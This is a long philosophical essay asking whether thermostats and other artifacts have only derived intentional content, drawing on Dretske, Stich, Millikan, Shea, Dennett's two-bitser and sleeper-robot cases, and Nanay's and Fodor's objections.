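An example supports the second premise. Suppose that magnetic north happens to be where the polar bears live. A compass indicates the direction of magnetic north but not the direction of the bears' habitat, because if the bears moved away, the needle would still point to magnetic north. This does not depend on how anyone reads the compass, since a magnetized needle would line up with the magnetic field even on an uninhabited planet.

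The first premise is much less secure, and the Texas A&M notes ask whether it has counterexamples. Laws of nature seem to provide some. Suppose a museum owns every copper object in the universe and nothing else. It is a law that copper objects expand when heated, but not that the museum's objects do. So statements of law are intensional too, yet expanding copper isn't about anything. Sentences about what a compass indicates may be intensional because they also describe a lawful dependence, not because the compass has anything like a thought.

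Even if the argument succeeds, indication is all the compass has of its own. When someone puts an iron bar beside it, the needle swings away from north and stops indicating north, rather than indicating it falsely. A navigator who complains that the needle is wrong is relying on a function that people gave it. *Robot Intentionality IV*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, describes the compass as being about north only in an "attenuated" sense.

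Feser (2010) discusses Dretske's contrast between a doorbell, whose function comes from people, and some bacteria, whose internal magnets work like a compass but have a natural function. In the northern hemisphere the earth's magnetic field slopes downward, so bacteria that follow it swim away from the oxygen-rich water near the surface, which can kill them. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into that water. If the function of their magnetic sense is to indicate where there is little oxygen, it misrepresents when the magnet is present. But if its function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field around them, it is accurate, because the magnet has changed that direction.

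### Which condition is the strip supposed to indicate?

Stich raises this difficulty for Dretske's account of learning. In his version of the rat's box, a single switch turns on the light and also closes a second switch, which connects the bar to the food dispenser. The state in the rat that indicates the light therefore also indicates that both switches are closed, that the city's power grid is working, that pressing the bar will produce food, and that the food will be Rat Chow. Stich agrees that the state doesn't have the function of indicating that the power grid is working. But he sees no way to decide whether its function is to indicate the light, the food or the Rat Chow, and Dretske leaves the notion of function largely to intuition in his books.

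The problem also arises outside the laboratory. Stich describes a dog, Fido, whose owner beats him when drunk and fumbles with the door lock on those evenings. Fido learns to hide in the basement when he hears the fumbling. The state that sends him there might have the function of indicating a sound, a drunk owner, a bad mood or a coming beating. If the owner comes home sober one night but fumbles because his hands are cold, Fido's state is accurate if its function is to indicate the sound, and false on the other readings.

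Stich finds indeterminacy in indication as well. Birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul, and viceroy butterflies look like monarchs. A bird's internal state can indicate monarchs where there are no viceroys, but where both are common it indicates only that a monarch or a viceroy is present. Stich imagines a region in which viceroys become gradually rarer from one end to the other, and there seems to be no point where one description stops being right and the other starts. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although he thinks parts of the failure point toward a better theory.

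A thermostat's strip raises the same question. If a candle warms the strip in a cold room, the thermostat misrepresents the temperature only if the strip's function is to indicate the temperature of the room, rather than its own temperature or that of the air touching it. Dretske's remarks about speedometers don't help much, because if an instrument represents whatever it is causally attached to, the strip may represent the air around it, which is warm.

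The designer's intention seems the obvious way to decide what a device has the function of indicating. Stich says that a thermostat's designer determines the strip's function. If she wanted a switch that responded to the temperature of the room, the open contact misrepresents the room. Evolution and conditioning, however, involve no such intention.

But the designer's intentions may not be precise enough to settle the content. Some thermostats have an anticipator, which opens the contact before the room reaches 20 °C. If the open contact has the content that the room is at 20 °C or above, such a thermostat misrepresents the room in every normal heating cycle, even though it works exactly as its designer wanted. Perhaps the content is instead that the furnace has run for long enough. This would usually be true when the contact opens and would still be false in the house with the candle. A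 designer who wanted a comfortable room may never have chosen between these contents, because the same wiring suits both.

An intention that is precise enough creates a different problem. Suppose the strip is about the room rather than the air beside the strip only because an engineer meant it to be. Then part of its content consists in what she intended, and that part is derived in the strong sense. Her intention must also be about the room rather than the air beside the strip. If human thoughts get their content from evolution and learning, as Dretske believes, we can ask about her thoughts what Stich asks about the rat's.

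### A gauge that nobody made

*Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an example Dretske used to test the importance of history. A whirlwind happens to assemble a car that is identical, molecule for molecule, to his own Toyota Tercel. Its gas gauge moves up and down with the gas in the tank, just as the original's does. But Dretske says this gauge does not have the function of indicating how much gas there is, so it doesn't represent the amount. If the needle later stuck at "F" with the tank empty, the gauge would not be misrepresenting anything.

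Dretske hoped that people who agreed about the car would also agree about Swampman, a molecular duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson that lightning assembles in a swamp. On theories like Dretske's, Swampman at first has no thoughts with content, because his brain states have no history to give them functions. Many philosophers find this absurd. Seager notes that Swampman's wide range of behavior makes it hard to believe that he does not think at all. Similarly, Ludwig notes that if someone had existed for exactly five minutes, people would still happily explain his actions by his reasons.

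The duplicate car example supports Dretske's view less than he hoped. People may agree that the duplicate's gauge represents nothing because they already think gauges get their content from makers and users, and this gauge has neither. They need not think that minds get their content in that way.

The two duplicates would also acquire functions differently. If a driver found the car and started relying on its gauge, the gauge would have a conventional function, as other gauges do. Swampman would not need a user. If he can learn as Davidson could, rewards would soon begin to connect some of his brain states to his movements because of what those states indicate, and on Dretske's account those states would then have functions and contents of their own. A thermostat assembled by the same storm could not acquire functions this way, because the results of its switching would not change its wiring.

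## Where artifacts get their functions

A thermostat's switching can affect whether factories make more thermostats wired the same way, though it never changes the thermostat's own wiring. If a model keeps houses warm, it sells well and other manufacturers copy it; if it leaves people cold, it disappears from the shops. One premise of the argument that artifacts have only derived content is that parts of devices get their functions only from designers or users. If sales and imitation can also give a part its function, that premise is false or at least needs a better defense.

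### What the maker or user meant

On the simplest account that supports the premise, an object has the function of doing something if somebody designed, made or uses it intending it to do that. A thermostat's strip then has the function of indicating the room's temperature because an engineer intended it to. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, points out that intentions alone can't be enough. Someone sitting at home can't give the Eiffel Tower the function of a giant bird's nest just by deciding to. Artiga therefore requires the person to have some control over the object.

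Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, have a more demanding theory. They start with use plans, which are series of actions that people take to reach a goal and that involve handling objects. The plan for a thermostat might be to mount it on an inside wall away from lamps and drafts, connect it to the furnace and set the dial. A person justifiably ascribes a capacity to an item as its function, relative to a use plan, if she meets three conditions:

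1. She believes that the item has the capacity, and that the plan achieves its goal partly because of it.
2. She can justify these beliefs, for instance by citing some physics.
3. She has passed the plan and the beliefs on to other people, or she has received the plan and been told that its designer has these beliefs.

An engineer can meet these conditions for the strip. A householder who has never heard of the strip can still meet them for the whole thermostat by reading the manual. But an inventor who hoped that a strip of plain brass would bend in the cold could not justify believing that it would, so she could not justifiably ascribe that function to it.

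On this theory, functions are relative to plans. Aspirin is a painkiller for someone who takes a high dose for a headache, and a blood thinner for someone who takes a low dose every day to prevent clots. A bimetallic strip could likewise have the function of starting a furnace in one plan and opening a garage door in another. If the strip's content comes from its function, its content is also relative to a plan. Plans exist only because people make and follow them, so the strip's content would be derived in the strong sense.

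Juvshik (2021), in *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, defends the related claim that something is an artifact of a certain kind only if it is the successful product of an intention to make an artifact of that kind. In his view, a carpenter's intention helps to cause a chair and is also part of what makes it a chair. This corresponds to the stronger of Horst's two senses of "derived".

But Juvshik's claim is about what makes something a thermostat, and leaves open where functions come from. Even if every thermostat needs a maker who meant to make one, some part of it could have a function that no maker intended. Sociologists call such functions "latent". In Artiga's example, a totem pole strengthens a group's sense of identity, although nobody in the group consciously intends it to. An account based purely on intentions can't count this as one of the pole's functions.

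### What earlier copies did

In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a formula for functions that doesn't mention intentions. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) states it this way: F is a function of S just in case F is a consequence of S's being there, and S is there because it does F. Hearts are there because they pump blood, and thermostats are on walls because they control furnaces. But the formula also counts effects that don't seem to be functions. It covers a small rock that keeps its place on a riverbed by holding up a larger rock, and a leaky gas hose that goes on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to fix it.

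Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, offers a definition that relies on copying. Roughly, an item has F as a "proper function" if it meets either of these conditions:

1. It is a copy of earlier items that did F, partly because of the features that it copies, and it exists because they did F.
2. It is the product of an earlier device that had the job of doing F, and that normally does F by producing an item like this one.

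The rock is not a copy of anything. The hose is a copy of earlier hoses, but their leaks don't explain why anyone made it. But the strip in a new thermostat seems to meet the first condition. Strips like it have been starting furnaces in cold houses for decades, and if they hadn't, the factory would not have made this one. The strip therefore has a selected function, whatever the factory's current workers intend.

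Millikan thinks the great advantage of basing functions on history is that it explains how things can be defective. A can opener that won't open any can is still for opening cans. The philosopher Robert Cummins instead defines a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. Millikan objects that clouds would then arguably have the function of making rain, because of what they contribute to the water cycle, although clouds aren't for anything. Also, a part has this kind of function only if it is able to contribute, so a broken part has no function to fail at. She suggests Cummins has described functioning *as* something, the way a rock may function as a paperweight.

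Millikan's second condition allows an artifact to get its function from someone's intentions. She holds that intentions themselves have proper functions, which are to bring about whatever the person intends. An inventor who builds a thermostat on an entirely new principle therefore gives it what she calls a "derived proper function", which is different from derived content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on artifacts illustrates derived proper functions with a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has been before. The new shade has the function of hiding the animal because the mechanism that produced it has that function, and nobody needs to have intended anything.

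Beth Preston keeps the first condition and drops the second. She also argues that people's intentions come from the same social process that reproduces their tools. For example, someone can intend to put a plate under a pot only in a culture that has both plates and potted plants. Crawford Elder similarly thinks that makers' intentions depend on the copying process and don't start or control it.

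Artifacts can get functions through copying even if the copying doesn't closely resemble natural selection. Preston argues in *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective* that the biological idea of fitness has no cultural counterpart, and that philosophers should study how people reproduce and use things. Artiga makes a similar point about competition, arguing that an umbrella would have the same function even if it were the only model on the market and no other type had ever existed. So the thermostat's strip could have a selected function even if no rival kind of thermostat had ever failed.

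The copying account also helps somewhat in deciding what the strip is supposed to indicate. People kept buying thermostats because their rooms stayed comfortable, and the strips contributed by following the temperature of the room. A strip that followed the temperature of the air beside it would have been no use in a house where that often differed from the temperature of the room. This is a reason to say that a strip heated by a candle misrepresents the room. But why people bought thermostats doesn't determine whether an open contact means that the room is at 20 °C or that the furnace has run for long enough, since the two usually went together in the houses of satisfied customers.

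### Systems that keep themselves going

A third group of philosophers bases functions on how parts help a system persist, rather than on intentions or copying. According to Shea's summary, Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard start with systems that are out of equilibrium with their surroundings and have to keep creating the conditions for their own persistence. For them, a part's function is what it contributes to that process. Matteo Mossio and other "organizational" theorists hold a similar view, in which the part helps maintain the organized whole and the whole in turn maintains the part.

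The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. This takes it away from the danger often enough that tumbling helps preserve both the bacterium and the machinery that makes it tumble.

A thermostat does nothing to maintain itself. Its switching keeps the house warm but doesn't repair its strip or clean its contact. It may contribute to a larger system that does maintain itself, such as the family living in the house, but then its function depends on what it does for the family, and it has none of its own. This agrees with the view that thermostats have only borrowed content, but the reason is that they don't maintain themselves, not that they were designed. An engineered organism that maintained itself could have functions of its own.

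It isn't obvious where self-maintenance begins, because some machines do a little of it. Peter Godfrey-Smith uses the term "self-production" for what organisms do, to distinguish them from a car that monitors its own condition and fixes some of its problems.

A more serious difficulty is that many natural functions do nothing for the survival of the animal that has them. Griffiths (Paul) gives the example of several species of small Australian marsupials, whose males put so much into a single mating season that they greatly increase their risk of dying. Some male spiders mate even though the female will eat them. A defender could say that the lineage persists rather than the individual. But the account would then depend on reproduction after all, and someone could ask why a long line of thermostats, each made because the earlier ones worked, doesn't persist in the same way.

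### Shea's four sources

Shea combines several of these ideas. He thinks that content in the simpler kinds of psychological system depends on "task functions", and his definition has two parts. The first is that the system must produce the outcome robustly, which means in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. The second is that the outcome must have at least one of four sources:

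- natural selection, if producing the outcome has contributed to the evolutionary success of systems of that type
- learning from feedback, if it has led the system to go on producing the outcome
- persistence, if the system is an organism and the outcome has helped to keep it alive
- deliberate design, if someone intended the system to produce the outcome

Shea includes design as a source of functions because people can build things that the other three processes would never favor. He imagines a robot that can find its way to a power source from many starting points and then uses the energy to blow itself up. People can also give a living thing a function that conflicts with its natural ones, for example by using a glow worm as a switch that turns on the heating when it gets dark.

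But Shea sets design aside almost immediately. He is trying to explain content without assuming any mental states, and what someone designed a system to do depends on the designer's mental states. Of functions based on design he writes, "It does not form part of our account of where underived content comes from." He then turns to "another way content can arise derivatively", as when a computer database represents whatever its programmer intends. The word "another" implies that content based on design is derivative too, so he does treat a designed device's content as derived, though mostly in passing. His stated reason, that the function depends on a designer's mind, may show only that the content is derived in the causal sense.

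A simple thermostat may not have a task function. Shea says that 19.5 °C, 20 °C and 20.5 °C don't count as different inputs to a mechanism that responds to all three. On his view, a plant that closes its flowers in the evening in response to temperature alone has no task function, but if it also responds to light, it has a very simple one. By the same standard, a thermostat with only a bimetallic strip seems to have no task function, however carefully someone designed it.

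Shea's own example is a slightly better thermostat, which has one sensor for sunlight and another for thermal expansion and controls both a radiator valve and an air vent. Because it can predict the sun's warming effect, it keeps the room's temperature a little steadier. He concludes that this device has representational content, but that mentioning the content explains little or nothing that a description of its causes and effects would not. He thinks talk of representation may be practically indispensable for a sophisticated computer-guided missile.

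Egan (2020) argues in *Content is pragmatic* that people's interests also help to fix content in the natural cases. In a frog's usual surroundings, the brain state that makes it snap its tongue correlates with flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects. Shea holds that the state represents nutritious flying objects, because that correlation explains most directly how the frog gets fed. Egan replies that all three correlations are equally real, and that the preference for the simpler explanation comes from theorists. If she is right, the content of the frog's state depends partly on the people describing it, and frogs differ less from thermostats than Shea suggests.

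### Four test cases

The accounts often agree about ordinary household thermostats, so unusual cases are a better test. The table shows whether each device has the function of controlling a room's temperature.

| Device | Intention | Copying | Self-maintenance | Shea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off prototype that never worked | Yes, if its designer had good reason to expect it to work | Yes for Millikan, no for Preston | No | Apparently not, as it never produced the outcome |
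| Millionth copy of a successful model | Yes | Yes | Not of its own | Yes, if it is robust enough |
| Thermostat used only as a paperweight | Yes in its maker's plan, no in its owner's | Yes | No | Yes, if it was robust enough when installed |
| Thermostat formed by accident | Not until someone uses it as one | No | No | No |

Most philosophers think that a new invention can have a function before it works. Artiga imagines the inventor of the zipper holding an early version and thinking that it is for joining two edges but doesn't do it yet. On Preston's account, this early version can't have that function, because there were no earlier zippers to copy. On Millikan's account it can, but only because of the inventor's intention. If Millikan is right about failed prototypes, they are the artifacts that best fit the premise that functions come from designers.

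A maker's intention does not always determine what the product is, though. Juvshik discusses someone who sets out to make a chair and pushes some dirt into a little pile. The pile isn't a chair, partly because nobody can sit on it. A chair with a broken leg is still a chair, so an artifact need not work to belong to its kind. But a bad enough prototype may not be a thermostat at all.

Nearly everyone can agree that the thermostat on the desk is still for controlling a room's temperature. Juvshik says that a coffee mug doesn't become a paperweight however regularly someone uses it as one, and Houkes and Vermaas can say that the maker's plan is the proper one because society recognizes it. But suppose that sunlight from the window warms the strip and the contact opens, although the room is cold. If having the function of indicating something is enough for content, the thermostat would be misrepresenting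 the room's temperature, even though it isn't connected to anything and nobody is looking at it. People who find that hard to believe may think that content also requires something that uses the signal.

On all of the accounts, the accidental thermostat initially has no function, which many people will find surprising. Juvshik discusses an accidental car like Dretske's. He suggests that people want to call it a car because it looks like one, because such a complex object seems to need a designer, or because they imagine driving it away. He thinks that actually driving it away might be enough to make it a car. Millikan compares accidental duplicates to fool's gold, which people can mistake for gold even if they know what "gold" means.

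The accounts disagree about how such a device could acquire a function. On an intention account, someone could give it a function by hanging it on a wall and connecting it to a furnace. On a copying account, that wouldn't be enough, but if a manufacturer copied the device because it worked, the copies would have a function that the original lacked.

Shea describes a battery-powered device that assembles itself when an earthquake strikes an engineer's workshop. It moves along the bench and always stops at the same place, which happens to have a power source. At first, he says, nothing makes stopping there a success or stopping elsewhere a failure. Once recharging has kept the device going for a while, reaching the power source becomes its task function, even though nobody gave it that function. Strictly speaking, his definition counts persistence only for organisms. But he also describes a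 version that would count as learning, in which the target changes at random until the device happens to recharge, and then stays fixed.

### Does copying still depend on intentions?

The millionth copy is the case that most threatens the premise. Suppose a manufacturer adds the anticipator, the wire that makes the furnace stop early, only to hold the coil steady, and nobody notices its other effect. Customers find these thermostats more comfortable than others, rival manufacturers copy the whole design, and thirty years later the wire is in every model. On a copying account, the wire now has the function of stopping the furnace early, even though no designer or user gave it that function, since none of them knew it had that effect.

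The strip is different because the engineers knew what it would do. But if copying can turn an unnoticed effect into a function, it can presumably do the same for a noticed one. The strip in the millionth thermostat would then have its function even if everyone who understood thermostats had retired and the factory was following old drawings.

Defenders of the premise will reply that copying depends on people's intentions at every step. Artiga notes that artifacts generally need an outside agent to reproduce them. Buyers chose the better thermostats because they wanted to be comfortable, and manufacturers copied those thermostats because they wanted to sell more. Juvshik finds relevant intentions even when the people on the factory floor have none. In an example from Hilary Kornblith, Harry makes carabiners without knowing what they are for, but their designer knows. An automated factory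 can make frozen yogurt without anyone attending to it, but its builders intended it to make frozen yogurt.

Thermostats would not exist without these intentions, but the premise is the stronger claim that the strip has its function only because someone gave it that function. A buyer who wants a warm house doesn't give a function to a strip she has never heard of. Her choice helps explain why the strip has its function, but she doesn't intend that function. Similarly, a mating display spreads because other animals notice it and respond, so its history depends on their perceptions and preferences. But few people would conclude that the display's function consists in what those animals want.

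Preston would add that the buyers' and makers' intentions are themselves products of copying. But she also concludes that human purposes and the functions of artifacts are inseparable, and that it no longer makes sense to ask which came first. If so, the functions of artifacts don't simply come from people's purposes, but they aren't independent of them either.

Artiga tries to accommodate both sides. On his theory, a typical artifact function is an effect that someone with control over the object intends it to have, and that explains why people have reproduced objects of that type. Hammers meet both conditions. An amulet against the evil eye meets only the first and the totem pole only the second, so their functions are less typical, but they still count. The strip in a mass-produced thermostat would meet both. If everyone forgot what it was for, it would still have a function because people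 had reproduced strips of that type for their effect.

The reply is stronger when people copy something because of what they believe about it. No amulet has ever protected anyone from the evil eye, but people still make them. Artiga also mentions Preston's suggestion that bug zappers may increase the number of mosquitoes nearby. In such cases, people's beliefs explain the copying, because there has been no success at the supposed job that could explain it. Similarly, an unconnected dummy thermostat might sell well to offices if people felt warmer after turning the dial. Any function it had of controlling the temperature would come from what people thought or intended.

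A thermostat's owner can notice that her house is cold without having any beliefs about the thermostat's bimetallic strip. Whether she is satisfied depends largely on whether the strip has tracked the room's temperature, and whether the factory makes more thermostats depends on customers like her. This complicates Dretske's contrast between thermostats and rats, in which the strip's wiring, unlike the rat's, depends on what an engineer knew. That seems right for the first thermostat. Engineers usually still know what the strip indicates when the millionth is made, but its wiring can also be explained without appealing to their knowledge, because earlier strips indicated the room's temperature and so kept customers warm.

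## Dennett's reply that human content is derived as well

Even if people gave a thermostat's strip every function it has, and copying added nothing, the argument from assigned functions would still need its third premise, that content is derived if it rests on a function someone gave. Nanay (2006) observes in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* that philosophers who defend machines usually deny that a machine's content is derived. Daniel Dennett accepted that it is, but argued that human content is derived too, because natural selection designed human beings much as engineers design machines. If he is right, having derived content doesn't distinguish a thermostat from a person.

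### A vending machine goes to Panama

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett (1995) starts with a soft-drink machine that accepts US quarters. Its coin detector, which he calls a "two-bitser", normally goes into a certain physical state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter, and accepts the coin. Sometimes it also goes into Q for a slug (a worthless disc) or rejects a good quarter. People call these mistakes, but the laws of physics explain why it accepts a slug just as well as why it accepts a quarter. If one kind of slug became common, the owners might buy a better detector, and forgers might then make better slugs. Dennett says that only the intentions of designers, owners and users make the device a detector of quarters and not of quarters-or-slugs.

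Panama's quarter-balboa coin has its own design and lettering, but those minted between 1966 and 1984 match US quarters in weight, thickness, diameter and metal, because American mints struck them from the same stock. A standard vending machine can't distinguish them. Suppose someone installs the two-bitser, unaltered, in a drinks machine in Panama. It still goes into the same physical state when it receives a quarter, a quarter-balboa or a good slug, but accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake.

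It is hard to say when this change happened. Dennett imagines that the device has a counter, which stands at 1,435,792 after ten years in the United States, and that nobody resets it. The first quarter-balboa in Panama takes it to 1,435,793. This could be a correct detection of a quarter-balboa or another misidentification of one as a quarter. Nothing inside the device, including the counter, determines which it is, since the Panamanian government could have ordered an identical device specially for quarter-balboas.

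Dennett's answer depends on why the device is there. If its new owners chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct. If it reached Panama by accident, the first acceptance means nothing, although the device may become a quarter-balboa detector once people come to rely on it. They need no specific intention and may simply fall into the habit of using it. Dennett compares this to Darwin's observation that people sometimes select traits in domestic animals without realizing it.

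Dennett (1993) explains in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* that he chose a device even simpler than a thermostat so that everyone would agree that no deep fact about the machine determines which coins it gets wrong. His opponents then have to explain where such a fact comes from in more complicated cases.

One of those cases is the frog that snaps at flies. Dennett imagines zookeepers who rescue some frogs and feed them by launching food pellets past them. After some generations, none of the frogs has ever seen a fly. Frogs whose eyes are better at detecting pellets eat more and leave more offspring. Eventually the state that triggers the tongue seems to be about pellets, but there is no exact moment at which it stopped being about flies.

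Dennett makes a similar argument about people, using a version of Hilary Putnam's "Twin Earth" thought experiment. Another planet has no horses, but it has animals that look exactly like them. Someone taken there in her sleep wakes, sees one and thinks it is a horse. On Putnam's view, her thought is false. Dennett thinks this depends on whether her concept was of a particular species or of anything that looks like a horse. If she knows little biology and has never needed to distinguish the two, there may be no fact about which it was. He also mentions a story, which he says may not be true, that the Siamese once had a word for cats but had seen only Siamese cats. Their past use of the word may not have settled whether it applied to the other kinds they later met.

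These cases suggest that a thought's content can be indeterminate and can depend on things outside the thinker. But neither point would make the content derived in the strong sense that the argument about artifacts needs, because neither requires anyone to intend or interpret the content. The two-bitser's content seems to change because its owners want a different coin, while the frog's changes because of what frogs eat. The zookeepers cause the frog's change, but they don't need any view about what goes on in a frog's brain.

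### A robot with a sleeping owner

Dennett's next case involves a much more independent machine. Suppose a woman wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by staying frozen in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for over four hundred years, and she can't rely on her distant descendants to provide them. She could install it somewhere with plenty of water and sunlight, but someone might build a freeway there. So she puts it inside a giant robot that can move. Dennett compares staying in one place to the strategy of plants, and moving to that of animals.

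Because she will be unconscious, the robot has to find fuel and avoid danger without her. She can't foresee every situation, so she can't program a response to each one. Other robots protecting other sleepers will compete for the same energy, and hers will have to decide quickly whether to cooperate with them, although it has no foolproof way to identify traitors. It will set its own secondary goals, and some of the resulting projects may last a century or turn out badly for her. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission. All its preferences will have developed from the ones she gave it, but in ways she can't control.

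If artifacts can have only derived content, the sleeper is the source of all the content in her robot, however little its projects have to do with her interests. Dennett calls this position "client centrism" and argues that anyone who accepts it should say the same about people. Richard Dawkins calls people "survival machines" for their genes. Natural selection shaped human bodies by favoring whatever helped genes make more copies of themselves, yet people also have projects that do nothing for their genes, such as taking a vow of celibacy. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett says he was surprised that philosophers dismissed this comparison as too radical. Biologists agree that bodies are products of such a process, though they disagree about how much that matters.

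The argument has three premises:

1. All of the robot's content is derived, because someone designed the robot to serve her own interests.
2. Natural selection designed human beings to serve the "interests" of their genes.
3. No other difference between humans and the robot makes human content original and the robot's derived.

It follows that all human content is derived. Someone who finds this unacceptable can give up the first premise and allow that the robot's content is as real as a person's, as Dennett recommends in his 1995 book. In earlier passages that Nanay quotes, Dennett accepts the conclusion and says that a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic content than a list on paper. Both positions give the robot's content the same status as its owner's.

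Searle and the phenomenal intentionality theorists could reject the third premise, but not on the ground that someone gave the robot its functions.

### Predicting a rational agent

Dennett can treat people and robots alike partly because of his own account of content. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) describes three strategies for predicting behavior. The first is to use physics, as a cook does informally when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The second is to assume that a thing will work as designed, which lets someone predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The third, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever serves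 those wants. For example, she would predict that a chess computer won't take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook.

Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if people could reliably predict much of its behavior by interpreting it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It has a particular belief if the interpretation that predicts best includes that belief.

This may seem to let in too much, since a lectern behaves just as it would if it believed it was at the center of the civilized world and wanted to stay there. Dennett replies that describing the lectern this way doesn't help people predict anything new, because everyone already knew it would stay where it was.

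Dennett also denies that beliefs depend on how clever the observer is, because observers don't get to choose whether predictions based on ascribing beliefs succeed. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, as an engineer can predict what a thermostat will do. Dennett thinks they would still miss something real. Suppose a woman learns by telephone that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner within the hour, and she asks him to buy wine on the way. Someone who hears only her side of the call can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian using physics could make the same prediction only by calculating an enormous number of events, including every collision the car avoids.

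On this account, content doesn't depend on anyone actually interpreting the system, because the pattern that makes the predictions succeed would exist even if nobody looked for it.

### Adding to the thermostat

A simple thermostat barely meets Dennett's standard. He first allows it about half a dozen beliefs, such as the belief that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but then says this is too generous because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to different equipment. At most, it believes that something is too far in one direction or the other. That belief is about a particular boiler only because the thermostat is attached to it.

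Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can see people huddling and shivering, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough knowledge of geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the boiler's fuel, finds a cheap and reliable dealer, and checks the weather stripping. A visual system that could do more than detect shivering would require very complicated changes inside the device.

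Each addition to the device leaves fewer other jobs it could do without changes to its internal organization, and fewer ways to interpret its states so that they make sense together. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, although Dennett thinks others are always possible in principle. If someone moved the device to a train, it would detect the change and respond, whereas the two-bitser could never detect that it was in Panama.

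The improved thermostat would also respond differently to a candle placed under its strip in a cold room. A simple thermostat has no way to detect the resulting error. The improved one could see people shivering and hear them complain, and might conclude that the strip was unreliable. This makes it much more natural to interpret the improved device's state as being about the room, because the new evidence is about the room rather than the strip.

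Jonathan Bennett agrees with Dennett on much but wanted a stricter standard for ascribing concepts. For example, an observer may credit an animal with a concept of food if it helps unify the various situations in which the animal behaves in a certain way. A simple thermostat would probably fail this test, since "the strip is cold" already covers every situation in which it starts the furnace. Dennett sees only differences of degree here, and replies that what one theorist regards as a unifying concept, another may regard as shorthand for a list of separate reflexes.

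Precise content isn't always original. A contract can be much more precise than a vague worry, although the contract's content is derived and the worry's presumably isn't. The improved thermostat's content depends less on people because the device's own interactions with the room now help determine that content, not because the content is more precise. Before, only the installer's intentions determined it.

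### Whether natural selection has content to lend

Fodor ridiculed Dennett's view by remarking, "Teddy bears are artificial, but real bears are artificial too." The serious objection behind the joke is that natural selection has no thoughts, so human beings can't get the content of their thoughts from it in the way a timetable gets its content from a clerk's thoughts about trains.

Fodor also objected that selection can't determine whether a frog's state is about flies or small dark moving things. Later he attacked the idea of selection itself. According to a hostile blog post, *the disconnect between biology*, he argued that talk of selection "for" a trait is only a metaphor, because no agent does the selecting. If he were right, selection couldn't make pumping, rather than thumping, the function of hearts, and every theory that bases content on selected functions would face a serious problem.

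Dennett replies that the frog's past environment often favors one interpretation over another, and that where it doesn't, there is no further fact to find. He thinks some indeterminacy is necessary for evolution, because selection needs existing variation that it can put to new uses. He agrees that selection has no foresight, but says that engineers differ from it only in degree. Some are brilliant, while others adopt whatever design occurs to them.

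This last reply doesn't answer the objection about where content comes from. Even an unimaginative engineer can want a switch to respond to temperature, and that desire is about temperature, whereas natural selection doesn't want anything. Ringen, a critic of Dennett, thinks biologists can explain "selection for" without referring to intentions. That would defend selected functions against Fodor's criticism, but it would undermine the claim that human content is derived from the content of something else.

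Nanay objects that natural selection doesn't explain human content the way a programmer's design explains a computer's. Something external can help explain a feature without the feature being derived from it. His shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its color derived. A programmer's design, by contrast, is enough, he says, to explain why a computer has the function of doing a certain calculation. Nanay also notes that natural selection, unlike a programmer, has no plan, but he thinks Dennett can accept this difference.

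Nanay finds two problems in the human case. The first comes from Elliott Sober, who argues that selection only eliminates individuals and doesn't explain why the survivors have their traits. If a woman has a useful trait because of a mutation and her daughter inherits it, the mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has it. The early death of an uncle who lacked the trait makes no difference. Karen Neander replies that selection can help explain why individuals have such traits when its effects accumulate over generations. Nanay has also argued against Sober elsewhere, but his second objection doesn't depend on Sober being right.

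The second problem is how to define a type of trait. Past hearts spread because they pumped blood, but this gives a heart today the function of pumping only if it is the same type of trait. Nanay argues that nobody can define the type without circularity. Defining it by function would assume what Dennett needs to explain. Shape doesn't work, since a malformed heart is still a heart, and fish hearts have one auricle while amphibian hearts have two. Descent doesn't work either, since an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg share an ancestry but are different types of trait. Nanay thinks counting only recent ancestors doesn't solve this, because deciding how recent they must be brings function back in.

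A defender could answer that what earlier wings did for birds is a historical fact, which biologists can establish before they assign a function to any living bird's wing. If this answer fails, the problem also affects Millikan's theory and perhaps mass-produced thermostats, which have to be the same type as earlier ones. But Nanay's point about the shirt doesn't depend on how biologists classify traits. Even if selection fully explained why people have thoughts, it wouldn't follow that the content of those thoughts was borrowed.

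### Four conclusions

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa find four claims that Dennett appears to want to establish:

1. Humans lack original content.
2. Humans have only derived content.
3. There is no distinction between original and derived content.
4. There is no such thing as original content.

They argue that he doesn't establish any of these claims for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also hard to reconcile, since the second relies on a distinction that the third denies. If the second and fourth were both true, human content would be derived but have no original source, which is the regress that led philosophers to posit original content.

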